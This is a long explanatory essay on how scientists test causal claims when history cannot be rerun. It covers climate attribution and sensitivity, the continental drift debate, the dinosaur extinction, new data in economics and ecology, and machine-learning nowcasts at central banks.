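Nearly all climate scientists agree that human emissions caused most of the warming since the late nineteenth century. Nobody can rerun that period without the emissions, and as the climate scientist Noah Diffenbaugh told the Associated Press in 2019, there is only one Earth. But if greenhouse gases warm the planet, scientists should also find particular changes in radiation, in past climates and in the temperature high above the ground. They can therefore test the explanation in many ways on one planet, and any rival explanation has to pass the same tests.

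### From the laboratory to the ice ages

In 1859, the physicist John Tyndall showed in his laboratory that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, the form in which the Earth loses heat to space. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much warming extra carbon dioxide would cause. In 1900, Knut Ångström found that changing the amount of the gas in a tube barely affected how much heat got through, and he objected that the air already held enough carbon dioxide to absorb all the radiation the gas could.

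Unlike the gas in a tube, the atmosphere gets colder with height. Infrared radiation escapes to space from the level where the air above is thin enough to let it through. Extra carbon dioxide raises that level, and the colder air there emits less. The Earth then gains more energy than it loses until it has warmed.

This change in the energy balance is called *forcing*. If the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from *C*₀ to *C*, the forcing in watts per square metre is approximately

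5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀)

Doubling the concentration therefore adds 3.7 watts. The rise from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 425.6 in 2025 adds about 2.2 watts. With no other changes, a doubling would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks change that figure. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

Instruments have since measured the effect outdoors. In 2001, Harries and colleagues compared satellite measurements from 1970 and 1997 and found that less radiation was escaping at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide and methane absorb. Feldman and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at sites in Oklahoma and Alaska, the radiation reaching the ground from carbon dioxide had grown by 0.2 watts per square metre in a decade, as theory predicted. These measurements confirm the forcing, but they don't show how much warming it causes.

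Past climates help limit estimates of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. During the last ice age, large ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gas levels reduced the energy the Earth absorbed by very roughly 8 watts per square metre, a little more than two halvings of carbon dioxide would. If a doubling caused 4.5°C of warming, the Earth should have been almost 10°C colder, but most reconstructions put the cooling at 4 to 7°C. This is the main reason Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, thought more than 4.5°C of warming per doubling unlikely.

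### Why a cooling stratosphere rules out the sun

A *fingerprint* is a pattern of change that points to one cause. A clear example is found in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. Ozone there absorbs sunlight, so a brighter sun would warm the stratosphere as well as the surface. Extra carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere instead. The stratosphere loses heat mainly when its carbon dioxide radiates to space, and adding more increases that radiation without absorbing much more sunlight.

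| Cause | Surface and lower atmosphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide | Warms | Cools |
| Brighter sun | Warms | Warms |
| Large volcanic eruption | Cools for a few years | Warms for a few years |
| Loss of ozone | Changes little | Cools, especially in the lower part |

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated in 1967 that rising carbon dioxide would cool the stratosphere, before satellites could measure it. Satellites later found the cooling, but UCLA's *Stratospheric cooling* explains that damage to the ozone layer and its later recovery made carbon dioxide's effect hard to isolate in the lower stratosphere. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature*, therefore added measurements from 25 to 50 kilometres up. Carbon dioxide causes strong cooling there and natural fluctuations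 are small, so human influence became five times easier to detect. Qiang Fu, one of the researchers, says in *New evidence that climate change is caused by human activities* that 10 to 15 years of such data are enough to detect the effect with high confidence. Climate scientists can therefore detect an effect sooner by measuring where natural fluctuations are small, which macroeconomists can rarely do.

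### Dividing the warming among its causes

*Detection and attribution* uses fingerprints to estimate how much of the warming each cause produced. In the standard method, scientists

1. run climate models with only greenhouse gases changing, then with only aerosols (small airborne particles, many of which reflect sunlight), then with only the sun and volcanoes, which gives a pattern *x* for each cause;
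2. run the models for centuries with no outside changes, to estimate how much temperatures vary naturally;
3. fit the observed pattern *y* with the regression *y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + ε, giving less weight to features that vary a lot naturally;
4. conclude that they have detected a cause if the confidence interval for its β excludes zero;
5. check that the unexplained part, ε, is no larger than natural variability.

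Suppose the greenhouse-only runs show 1.6°C of warming and β₁ is 0.9, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.1. The gases then caused about 1.4°C of warming, with a range of 1.1 to 1.8°C. Because β rescales each pattern, a model can overestimate the total warming and still lead to the right estimate, provided the shape of its pattern is right.

Critics object that the estimate of natural variability comes from models. The thermometer record can't replace that estimate because it is too short and already contains the human influence. If models understate slow natural swings, the confidence intervals are too narrow, and the check in step 5 may miss the problem because it uses the same estimate. In 2021, the economist Ross McKitrick also argued that the paper behind the method had misapplied a statistical theorem, so the method's estimates could be biased.

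These objections matter more for the exact percentages than for the main conclusion. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that average temperatures in 2016 to 2025 were 1.26°C above those of 1850 to 1900, and attributes 1.24°C of the warming to people, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that natural variability had added or subtracted at most about 0.2°C. Even three times that amount would explain only about half of the warming. A natural swing that warmed the air by drawing heat out of the oceans would have cooled them, but the oceans have warmed.

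### A forecast tested by a volcano

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put a layer of reflective droplets into the stratosphere. In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) used a climate model to predict that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. James Hansen told The Christian Science Monitor in June 1992 that this was "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate.

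The model predicted about half a degree of cooling, and the news report *Pinatubo global cooling on target* said that 1992 temperatures confirmed this. The US Geological Survey's *FIRE and MUD* puts the cooling at up to 0.4°C over large parts of the Earth. Record warmth returned as forecast, and 1998 became the hottest year measured until then. In *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996), Hansen, Sato and colleagues acknowledged that the model had somewhat overestimated the cooling, and noted that the response to a brief eruption depends only weakly on how much the Earth eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The forecast was therefore a good test of the model's short-term response but not of its long-term warming.

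Pinatubo also provided a test of the water vapour feedback. Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002), in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, ran a model with and without it. From June 1991 to the end of 1995, the observed cooling averaged 0.30°C. The model gave 0.31°C with the feedback and 0.19°C without it. Another process, such as a change in clouds, could have produced the same extra cooling. But satellites showed that water vapour had fallen by about 3 percent at the peak of the cooling, as the model predicted, which makes the water vapour explanation much more likely.

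### Seventeen old projections

Longer forecasts take decades to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with observations, four showed too much warming and three showed too little.

A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because its authors guessed future emissions badly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of forcing:

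implied transient response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

This measure estimates how much the planet will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled, and 14 of the 17 projections matched observations on it. The middle scenario that Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 overestimated warming by about 54 percent, but it assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty.

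The correction is less decisive than the rise from 10 to 14 suggests. Scientists don't know the actual forcing exactly, mainly because of aerosols, and wide uncertainty makes it easier for a model to count as consistent (RealClimate, 2019). Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting no change). The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

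Some of the early successes were also partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the delay caused by the oceans, which made their projected warming too fast, but they also left out methane and other gases, which made the forcing too small. These errors offset each other, as errors did in the Nebraska groundwater model. The 17 projections are also far from 17 independent tests, because they all concern the same planet over overlapping years. They are still impressive evidence, because scientists made the earliest ones when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades.

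### When satellites disagreed with thermometers

Since late 1978, American weather satellites have measured microwaves from oxygen in the air, which indicate its temperature. In the early 1990s, Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville found little or no warming of the lower atmosphere in these data. Thermometers showed the surface warming, and models predicted slightly faster warming above it. Sceptics used the conflict to question both the models and the thermometers.

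Engineers had designed the satellites for weather forecasting, and researchers had to join the records of nine of them. *A Reanalysis of the MSU Channel 2 Tropospheric Temperature Record* (Mears, Schabel and Wentz, 2003) describes how changes in orbit can create false trends. As a satellite sinks, it measures the air from a different angle. Wentz and Schabel showed in 1998 that correcting for this raised the trend by about 0.12°C per decade, but Christy and Spencer then made other corrections that largely cancelled the increase. The time of day when a satellite passes overhead also drifts. If it passes at 2 p.m. one year and at 5 p.m. some years later, it may record cooler air even if the climate hasn't changed.

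In 2005, Mears and Wentz found that Christy and Spencer had applied their correction for this drift wrongly. Christy and Spencer acknowledged the mistake, and fixing it raised their trend from 0.086 to 0.12°C per decade, according to Gavin Schmidt's *Et Tu LT?* (2005). The rival group's figure was 0.19°C. Weather balloons had seemed to confirm the original low trend, apparently because their readings contained an error too. Other researchers found that a bias in the daytime readings had also hidden some of the warming.

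The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* (2006), which Christy helped write, concluded that the global conflict no longer existed, although some discrepancies remained in the tropics. Scientists may have searched these data for errors only because the data contradicted their models, and they might not have looked as hard at data that agreed. This risk is real, but anyone could check the mistake in the drift correction, and the people with the most reason to defend the old figure accepted it.

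### How much warming from a doubling?

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979, a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Sherwood and colleagues narrowed the range in 2020 by combining evidence from feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and past climates. Nicholas Lewis reanalysed their evidence in 2022 with different inputs and a different prior, and got a much lower estimate.

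| Assessment | Range | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4.0°C | At least 66% |
| Lewis, 2022 | 1.8 to 2.7°C | 66% |

Past warming does little to narrow the range because aerosols have hidden an unknown part of the greenhouse effect and the oceans delay the response. If *T* is the warming so far, *F* the forcing and *N* the energy the Earth is still gaining, a simple estimate of sensitivity is

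3.7 × *T*/(*F* − *N*)

Suppose *T* is 1.2°C and *N* is 0.9 watts per square metre. If aerosols have cancelled little of the greenhouse forcing and *F* is 3.5, sensitivity is 1.7°C. If they have cancelled a lot and *F* is 2.0, sensitivity is 4.0°C. More precise thermometers would not help scientists choose between these answers.

Sherwood and colleagues accept that combining the evidence requires judgement. When they varied their assumptions, including the prior, their 66 percent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. Lewis's central estimate of 2.2°C is just below that range. The three kinds of evidence make a very low or very high value hard to defend, but more than forty years after Charney, scientists still disagree about values within his range.

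### Is warming speeding up?

Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming ran at 0.27°C per decade from 2016 to 2025, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. The world warmed by roughly 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2010. An increase of this size in the warming rate is hard to confirm from temperatures alone. If yearly temperatures scatter around the trend by 0.1°C, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.22°C per decade for a ten-year trend and 0.08°C for a twenty-year one, even if each year's deviation from the trend is independent of the others.

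Researchers have reached different conclusions from nearly the same temperature record. Beaulieu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could not yet detect a surge in warming beyond the rise that began in the 1970s. Foster and Rahmstorf reported a significant acceleration in 2025, after subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific), volcanoes and the sun. Subtracting these effects is sensible, but it makes the result depend on how well they estimated them.

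Scientists also disagree about the cause of the high warming rate. Hansen thinks climate sensitivity is well above the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C and that the IPCC underestimated the cooling from aerosols. Forster and colleagues attribute the rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker aerosol cooling, which could speed up warming even if sensitivity is near 3°C. In April 2026, Hansen and colleagues predicted that 2026 would be the hottest year on record. The forecast is clear, but one year's temperature is weak evidence about sensitivity because El Niño can easily shift it by a tenth of a degree.

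### Counting experts

Surveys have found strong agreement that people are causing warming. In 2013, Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers. About two-thirds took no position, and 97 percent of the rest accepted that people were causing warming. Critics pointed out that only 64 abstracts explicitly said people had caused most of the warming. Myers and colleagues avoided that problem in 2021 by asking scientists directly. Of 2,780 earth scientists, 91 percent said human activity was the main cause, and agreement was higher among those who had published the most on climate.

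A survey can show that specialists no longer dispute a claim, which is useful to people who can't judge the evidence themselves. But it doesn't test the claim independently, because climate scientists rely on much the same papers and data. Agreement on the cause of warming also does little to establish whether climate sensitivity is 2.2 or 4°C.

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a report by five dissenters, including Christy, Spencer and McKitrick. They argued that many models exaggerate warming and that warming probably does less economic damage than commonly believed. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) quotes the passage where the report cites Lewis's lower estimate of climate sensitivity against that of Sherwood and colleagues. That September, more than 85 scientists published a reply of over 400 pages, accusing the report of selecting and misrepresenting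 evidence. The US National Academies concluded the same month that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

The number of people on each side doesn't show who is right about sensitivity. But even Lewis's estimate implies nearly twice the warming that carbon dioxide would cause without feedbacks, so most of this dispute is about how much the world will warm and how much harm that will do. The early fingerprints are little help with either question.

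### Emulators and warmer worlds

A full climate model can take weeks on a supercomputer to simulate a century. A machine-learning *emulator* is trained to approximate one using much less computing time. In ClimateBench, a test that Watson-Parris and colleagues published in 2022, emulators train on simulations of several emissions scenarios and then predict one that the developers held back. That scenario's moderate emissions fall between those of the others, so the test mostly measures interpolation. Lütjens and colleagues later found that scaling each region's change with global temperature outperformed a large neural network on three of four variables.

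Other emulators step the atmosphere forward in time, as learned weather models do. Kochkov and colleagues reported in 2024 that NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, responded realistically when they warmed the sea surface by 1 or 2°C, but not by 4°C. Clark and colleagues trained an emulator called ACE2-SOM on simulated climates with different levels of carbon dioxide. It also did well at a level that was not in its training data, once the climate had settled. When carbon dioxide rose gradually, it reproduced the surface warming but produced impossible jumps in the stratosphere. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, its simulated climate warmed far too quickly and failed to conserve energy.

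Developers can also train an emulator on observations from cooler decades and test it on recent ones, but the recent decades are less than 1°C warmer. For warmer climates, they can compare the emulator only with another model. An emulator that perfectly reproduces the climate model it was trained on also reproduces that model's climate sensitivity, even if it is wrong.

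## How did new observations end the dispute over continental drift?

Geologists can't rerun the Earth's history, and they argued for about fifty years over whether continents move. Most changed their minds between 1966 and the early 1970s, after new instruments produced kinds of evidence that neither side had in the 1920s.

### Wegener's evidence and his critics

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the two continents share rock formations and fossils, including those of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic. Glaciers had also left scratched rock in places that are now tropical.

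Many geologists had explained why separate continents shared fossils by supposing that land between them had sunk as the Earth cooled and shrank. But gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser rock, so a continent could not simply sink and become ocean floor. Wegener agreed that the continents had once been connected, but proposed that they had moved apart.

The usual explanation for why geologists rejected drift, that nobody knew of a force that could move a continent, is false according to Oreskes's *Continental Drift*. Wegener had suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, which the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated were far too weak. But in the late 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these currents carry the continents along. Nobody could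 observe the currents, but many geologists read his papers and thought he had found the cause. American opposition continued, and Vine (1966), in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, still called the lack of a plausible mechanism one of the main stumbling blocks.

Oreskes puts more weight on what American geologists thought good science required. They believed in weighing several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to them to have started with his answer. They also worked out ancient climates from fossil animals by assuming that the present is a guide to the past. If the arrangement of continents had changed, tropical latitudes might not always have had tropical animals.

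American geologists also had a successful model that conflicted with drift. John Hayford and William Bowie had predicted gravity precisely across the United States by assuming that blocks of crust differ in density but all reach the same depth. Drift would have thickened the crust in some places by squeezing it, so geologists who trusted the model rejected drift. But the model's accuracy was weak evidence for its account of the crust, because mountains would also float if the crust beneath them were thicker instead of less dense.

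European geologists were more receptive to drift, but in the United States, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis largely ended the debate in 1933 by proposing that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. But land bridges and drift predicted the same fossils, so collecting more of the same kind would not have settled the dispute.

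Wegener cited old longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by more than 10 metres a year, a figure that others could check. But the errors in those measurements were hundreds of metres, and the true rate is about 2 centimetres a year, which was too slow for the instruments of the time to detect.

### Compasses in old rock

In the 1950s, British geophysicists began using the magnetism of old rocks to work out where they had formed. When lava cools, it becomes magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field. The field is roughly horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and its angle to the horizontal, *I*, depends on latitude:

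tan *I* = 2 tan(latitude)

A lava with an angle of 49° therefore formed at a latitude of about 30°. If it now lies at 60°, either the continent or the magnetic pole has moved. If only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent would give the same position for the old pole. European and North American rocks gave different positions, but these matched if the two continents were assumed to have once been joined.

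The result converted Keith Runcorn, who led one of the British groups, but few others. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, historians have suggested that most geologists didn't know the method well enough to appreciate the result, and that others waited because the specialists disagreed among themselves.

### The prediction of magnetic stripes

In the early 1960s, Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, which are long chains of underwater mountains. Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, combined this idea with evidence that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. They reasoned as follows:

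1. Molten rock rises at the ridge and becomes magnetised as it cools.
2. The sea floor spreads away from the ridge on both sides, and new rock fills the gap.
3. When the Earth's field reverses, the rock that forms next has the opposite magnetisation.
4. The sea floor therefore consists of stripes parallel to the ridge, with alternating magnetisation.

If the seafloor spreads at the same rate on both sides of a mid-ocean ridge, the magnetic stripes on one side should mirror those on the other. A ship can detect the stripes by towing a magnetometer, because the magnetic field is slightly stronger over some and weaker over others.

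The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected it as too speculative, according to the Geological Survey of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. The journals' caution was understandable. Vine later wrote that the hypothesis had very little concrete evidence at first, and he and Matthews had conceded that strongly and weakly magnetised rock could produce stripes without reversals.

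Dates for the reversals made the hypothesis much easier to test. If the most recent reversal happened 0.78 million years ago, the modern estimate, and its boundary lies 35 km from the ridge, the sea floor on that side has moved an average of about 45 mm a year. If the rate is steady, that rate and the dates of the earlier reversals determine where all the other boundaries should be. The table uses the dates available in 1966, when geologists put the last reversal at 0.70 million years ago.

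| Age of reversal | Distance from the ridge at 45 mm a year | Distance at 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 million years | 31.5 km | 7 km |
| 2.40 million years | 108 km | 24 km |
| 3.40 million years | 153 km | 34 km |

### Lava on land and a ship in the Pacific

Geologists dated the reversals using volcanic rock on land. They measured each rock's magnetisation and worked out its age from the decay of radioactive potassium into argon. In 1965, Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson compared an early set of dates with stripes at the Juan de Fuca Ridge, off the west coast of North America. The fit implied that the sea floor had spread at a very erratic rate, averaging 15 mm a year.

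Doell and Dalrymple corrected the dates in *Geomagnetic polarity epochs* (1966), using lava domes in New Mexico to redate the last reversal from 1 million to about 0.7 million years ago. They also discovered a brief period of normal magnetisation about 0.9 million years ago. The new dates implied that the Juan de Fuca sea floor had spread fairly steadily at 29 mm a year. Vine admitted that he and Wilson could have predicted the brief normal period if they had trusted their hypothesis enough to assume a steady rate. A successful prediction would have been more impressive than a better fit afterwards, but the new dates were independent of the stripes, and cores of deep-sea sediment confirmed them.

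The research ship *Eltanin* recorded the clearest magnetic stripes when it crossed the Pacific–Antarctic Ridge in 1965. *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge* (Pitman and Heirtzler, 1966) plotted one of the ship's magnetic profiles, Eltanin-19, below its mirror image. The two matched in fine detail to about 500 km on either side of the ridge. Malinverno notes that earlier work had shown symmetry to only about 100 km. The spacing of the stripes matched the known reversals of Earth's magnetic field over the past 3.4 million years if the sea floor had moved away from the ridge at 45 mm a year on each side.

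Pitman and Heirtzler had no lava dates older than 3.4 million years for comparison, so they used the profile to estimate the reversals of the past 10 million years. They then tested this longer history on the Reykjanes Ridge near Iceland, where the sea floor spreads at about 10 mm a year. After they shrank the distances by a factor of 4.5, the predicted and measured profiles generally agreed, particularly on the eastern side. Vine found a similar pattern at the Juan de Fuca Ridge, 11,000 km from the Pacific–Antarctic profile. Although the Earth has had only one history of reversals, researchers could use each ridge as a new test of whether the sea floor was spreading.

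### Ten earthquakes that slipped the right way

Mid-ocean ridges are broken into segments that don't line up, and a fault connects each segment to the next. Many geologists thought the faults had torn apart a once-continuous ridge. Wilson proposed in 1965 that the segments had usually been out of line from the start, and that the sea floor was spreading away from each of them. He called the faults between them *transform faults*.

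The two explanations predict opposite movements. Suppose a ridge runs north to south, and its northern segment lies east of its southern one. If the fault had torn the ridge apart, the rock north of the fault would have moved east relative to the rock south of it. But if the sea floor is spreading, then between the two segments, the rock north of the fault moves west, away from the northern segment, and the rock south of the fault moves east, away from the southern segment.

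Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, worked out the direction of slip from whether the first wave to reach each seismograph pushed the ground up or down. All ten of the earthquakes he studied on faults that offset the ridges had slipped in the direction Wilson predicted. If each had been equally likely to slip either way, the chance of all ten matching would have been 1 in 1,024. Earthquakes also occurred almost entirely between the ridge segments, as Wilson's theory implied, because farther out the rock on both sides of the fault moves in the same direction.

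Sykes used a new worldwide network of more than 125 standardised stations, which the United States had built largely to detect nuclear tests. Fewer than 1 percent of his readings contradicted his conclusions about how the faults had slipped, compared with 15 to 20 percent in many earlier studies. Other researchers had already analysed seven of the same earthquakes, but apparently hadn't noticed that the ones with sideways slip lay on these faults.

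### From the sea floor to direct measurement

In 1966, about 100 earth scientists met in New York, where Pitman and Heirtzler presented the Eltanin-19 profile, according to Science News' *A WWII submarine-hunting device helped prove the theory of plate tectonics*. Some geologists found the evidence "formidable" but others did not yet accept it as proof, according to an April 1967 report reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*. In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan showed that the Earth's surface moves as a set of rigid plates. Most geologists accepted this theory, called plate tectonics, by the early 1970s, though Jeffreys never did.

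Nobody had yet measured a continent moving. By the 1980s, researchers could do so by timing when radio signals from distant galaxies reached telescopes on different continents. *Geodesy by radio interferometry* (Herring, Shapiro and colleagues, 1986) found that North America and Sweden were moving apart by 19 mm a year, with a standard error of 10 mm. This agreed with the geological estimate of 15 to 17 mm, but the 95 percent interval for the measured rate just included zero. *Observing tectonic plate motions and deformations from satellite laser ranging* (Christodoulidis, Smith and colleagues, 1985) also reported the first signs of plate motion from laser measurements of the distance to satellites.

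Within a decade the measurements were good enough to help reveal an error in the geological rates. In *Effect of Recent Revisions to the Geomagnetic Reversal Time-Scale*, DeMets, Gordon and colleagues (1994) report that the measured rates correlated at 0.994 with the geological ones but were 6 percent slower on average. Other researchers had found that the magnetic reversals were older than geologists had thought, and correcting the dates reduced the gap to less than 2 percent. Plates had therefore moved at nearly the same average speed over a few years as over a few million.

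### Why this evidence persuaded people

Wegener also had evidence from many places, but his critics could explain most of it in other ways. The stripes were harder to explain otherwise because their spacing at many ridges had to match dates from lava on land. Someone who believed in land bridges had no reason to expect a magnetic boundary 108 km from a Pacific ridge and another 24 km from an Atlantic one. The earthquakes were persuasive because Wilson and his opponents predicted different directions of slip, so they could not both be right.

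Geologists accepted plate tectonics without a complete mechanism. They still debate how mantle currents move the plates, and Macmillan's *The Theory of Plate Tectonics and the Scientific Method* describes competing hypotheses. Hess's explanation was much like the one Holmes had offered more than thirty years earlier. This supports Oreskes's view that the lack of a mechanism was not the main obstacle to accepting drift, although the lack of one probably made other doubts easier to hold.

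### The asteroid and the dinosaurs

New evidence also settled part of the dispute over what killed the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from that time contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth. Critics replied that volcanoes can also emit iridium, and that huge eruptions had occurred in India at about the same time.

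Other geologists then found iridium in the same layer at sites around the world, along with quartz grains deformed by extreme pressure. In 1991, Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified a buried crater at Chicxulub in Mexico that was roughly 180 km wide and the same age as the clay. Few scientists now doubt that the impact happened, and most think it was the main cause of the extinction.

Scientists are less certain how much the eruptions contributed to the extinction. In 2019, two teams dated the Indian lava by different methods. One found a large pulse of eruptions shortly before the impact, while the other concluded that most of the lava erupted afterwards. Even perfect dates would not fully settle the question, because gas can escape before the lava does, and there is no similar extinction with an asteroid but no volcanoes to compare this one with.

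### What could play this part in economics and ecology?

Economists have already used payment records to help answer one question like Wilson's. In 2008, the American government sent households payments it had announced months earlier. People who plan ahead should have adjusted their spending when they heard the news, whereas people who live from one payment to the next should have spent more when the money arrived. The date of each payment depended on the last two digits of a Social Security number, which are effectively random. Broda and Parker (2014) used shopping records that households made with barcode scanners, and found that spending on household goods rose by about 10 percent in the week the money came.

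Tax records can be similarly useful. Chetty and colleagues (2014) used about 41 million observations from Denmark to study changes in pension policy, including a cut in the tax subsidy for high earners. They estimated that only about 15 percent of savers responded actively to such subsidies. The records were informative in both studies because the government had treated otherwise similar people differently.

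National policy seldom does this. Ten years of records from 10 million households still cover only 40 quarters of interest rates, and all the households face the same central bank. If that bank offsets most disturbances, as in the thermostat example, more detailed records will measure the misleading pattern more precisely. Payment records can show who spent a tax rebate, but like the regional comparisons described earlier, they can't show how the rebate affected the whole country.

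Environmental DNA, the genetic material that organisms leave in water, soil and air, is a promising source of new observations for ecologists. They can identify many of the fish in a lake from a few litres of water, which makes it practical to sample hundreds of lakes. But the method can mislead ecologists about where animals live, because currents carry DNA away from them. In a Swiss river, Deiner and Altermatt (2014) detected DNA from lake animals up to about 12 km downstream.

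DNA in old sediment can also extend ecological records by thousands of years. Murchie and colleagues reported in 2021 that DNA in frozen Yukon soil showed that mammoths and horses survived there until about 5,000 years ago, thousands of years after the youngest known bones. If so, they lived alongside people for millennia, which counts against the theory that hunters wiped them out quickly. But the climate and vegetation were changing too, so a later date doesn't show what finally killed them. Critics of similar findings elsewhere have argued that DNA from old bones can end up in younger sediment.

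Sensors supply far more data, though often about a single place. A sensor that measures the oxygen in a lake every ten minutes produces 52,560 readings a year. If the lake loses oxygen during a summer that is both unusually hot and unusually polluted, the readings can show exactly when the oxygen fell, but not how much the heat and the pollution each contributed. Ecologists would need data from lakes where one changed without the other to separate the two effects.

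## How do central banks and statistical agencies decide to trust opaque models?

Central banks now collect weekly records of electricity use, lorry traffic and online prices, and some use machine-learning models to estimate the state of the economy from them. Many of these models are opaque: nobody can easily follow how the inputs produce the answer. Banks have mostly come to trust the models by running them alongside older methods, and trust them more readily to describe the present than to choose an interest rate.

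### Estimating the present

A *nowcast* estimates the present or very recent state of the economy before official figures appear. The first official figure for output in October to December usually comes out around the end of January. By early December, a nowcaster already has November's business surveys, October's industrial production and the previous week's electricity use. These series have different frequencies and end on different dates.

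Output is quarterly, so the nowcaster has to link it to monthly movements. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are growth in the three months of a quarter, and *m*₋₁ and *m*₀ are growth in the two months before it, then

quarterly growth ≈ ⅓*m*₋₁ + ⅔*m*₀ + *m*₁ + ⅔*m*₂ + ⅓*m*₃

A lasting 1 percent fall in October takes a full percentage point off fourth-quarter growth. The same fall in December takes a third of a point off fourth-quarter growth and two-thirds off the next quarter's.

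The standard method is a dynamic factor model, which assumes that many series follow one or a few hidden factors:

*x*ᵢₜ = λᵢ*f*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ and *f*ₜ = *a f*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here *f* is roughly the general state of business, λᵢ is how closely series *i* follows it, *e* is noise peculiar to that series and *u* is a new shock. The French Treasury's *Improved GDP nowcasting using large datasets* (2020) notes that such models summarise large datasets with little computing power. They also handle missing months, because they can estimate *f* from whichever series have arrived.

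Suppose the nowcast for quarterly growth is 0.5 percent and a new figure for industrial production arrives:

1. The model expected production to rise by 0.2 percent, but it fell by 0.4 percent, so the surprise is −0.6.
2. The model multiplies the surprise by λ*P*/(λ²*P* + σ²), where *P* is the remaining uncertainty (variance) about the factor and σ² is the variance of the noise in production. With λ = 0.6, *P* = 0.5 and σ² = 0.32, the weight is 0.6, and the estimate of the factor falls by 0.36.
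3. Each unit of the factor adds 0.25 points to growth, so the nowcast falls by 0.09 points to 0.41 percent.

If production were a noisier series, with σ² = 1.32, the weight would be 0.2 and the nowcast would fall only to 0.47. A bad release can also raise the nowcast if the model had predicted a worse one. An economist can list how much each release moved the nowcast, which makes this model fairly easy to explain.

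A random forest is harder to explain. Each of its decision trees groups past quarters by their answers to questions such as whether electricity use fell by more than 2 percent, then predicts the average growth of the matching group. The forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown from a random part of the data. It can learn that weak lorry traffic matters only when orders are falling too, which a linear model would miss. But an ordinary forest can't predict growth lower than the lowest in its training data. A neural network can, but an economist with about a hundred quarters of data has little to check its extrapolations against.

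### The Czech comparison

The Czech National Bank began adding machine learning to its nowcasts in 2023. Its governor, Aleš Michl, described the results in a lecture at Kyoto University. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published the lecture in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank compared its economists with a single random forest of 1,000 simple models. The forest used dozens of indicators, including weekly data on electricity consumption and truck traffic, and nobody adjusted its forecasts. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement. Both used the same data and made their forecasts on the same day.

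The economists' average error in predicting quarterly growth was 0.21 percentage points, and the machine's was 0.22. The comparison has run live since 2023, so the machine's predictions could not have drawn on the outcomes.

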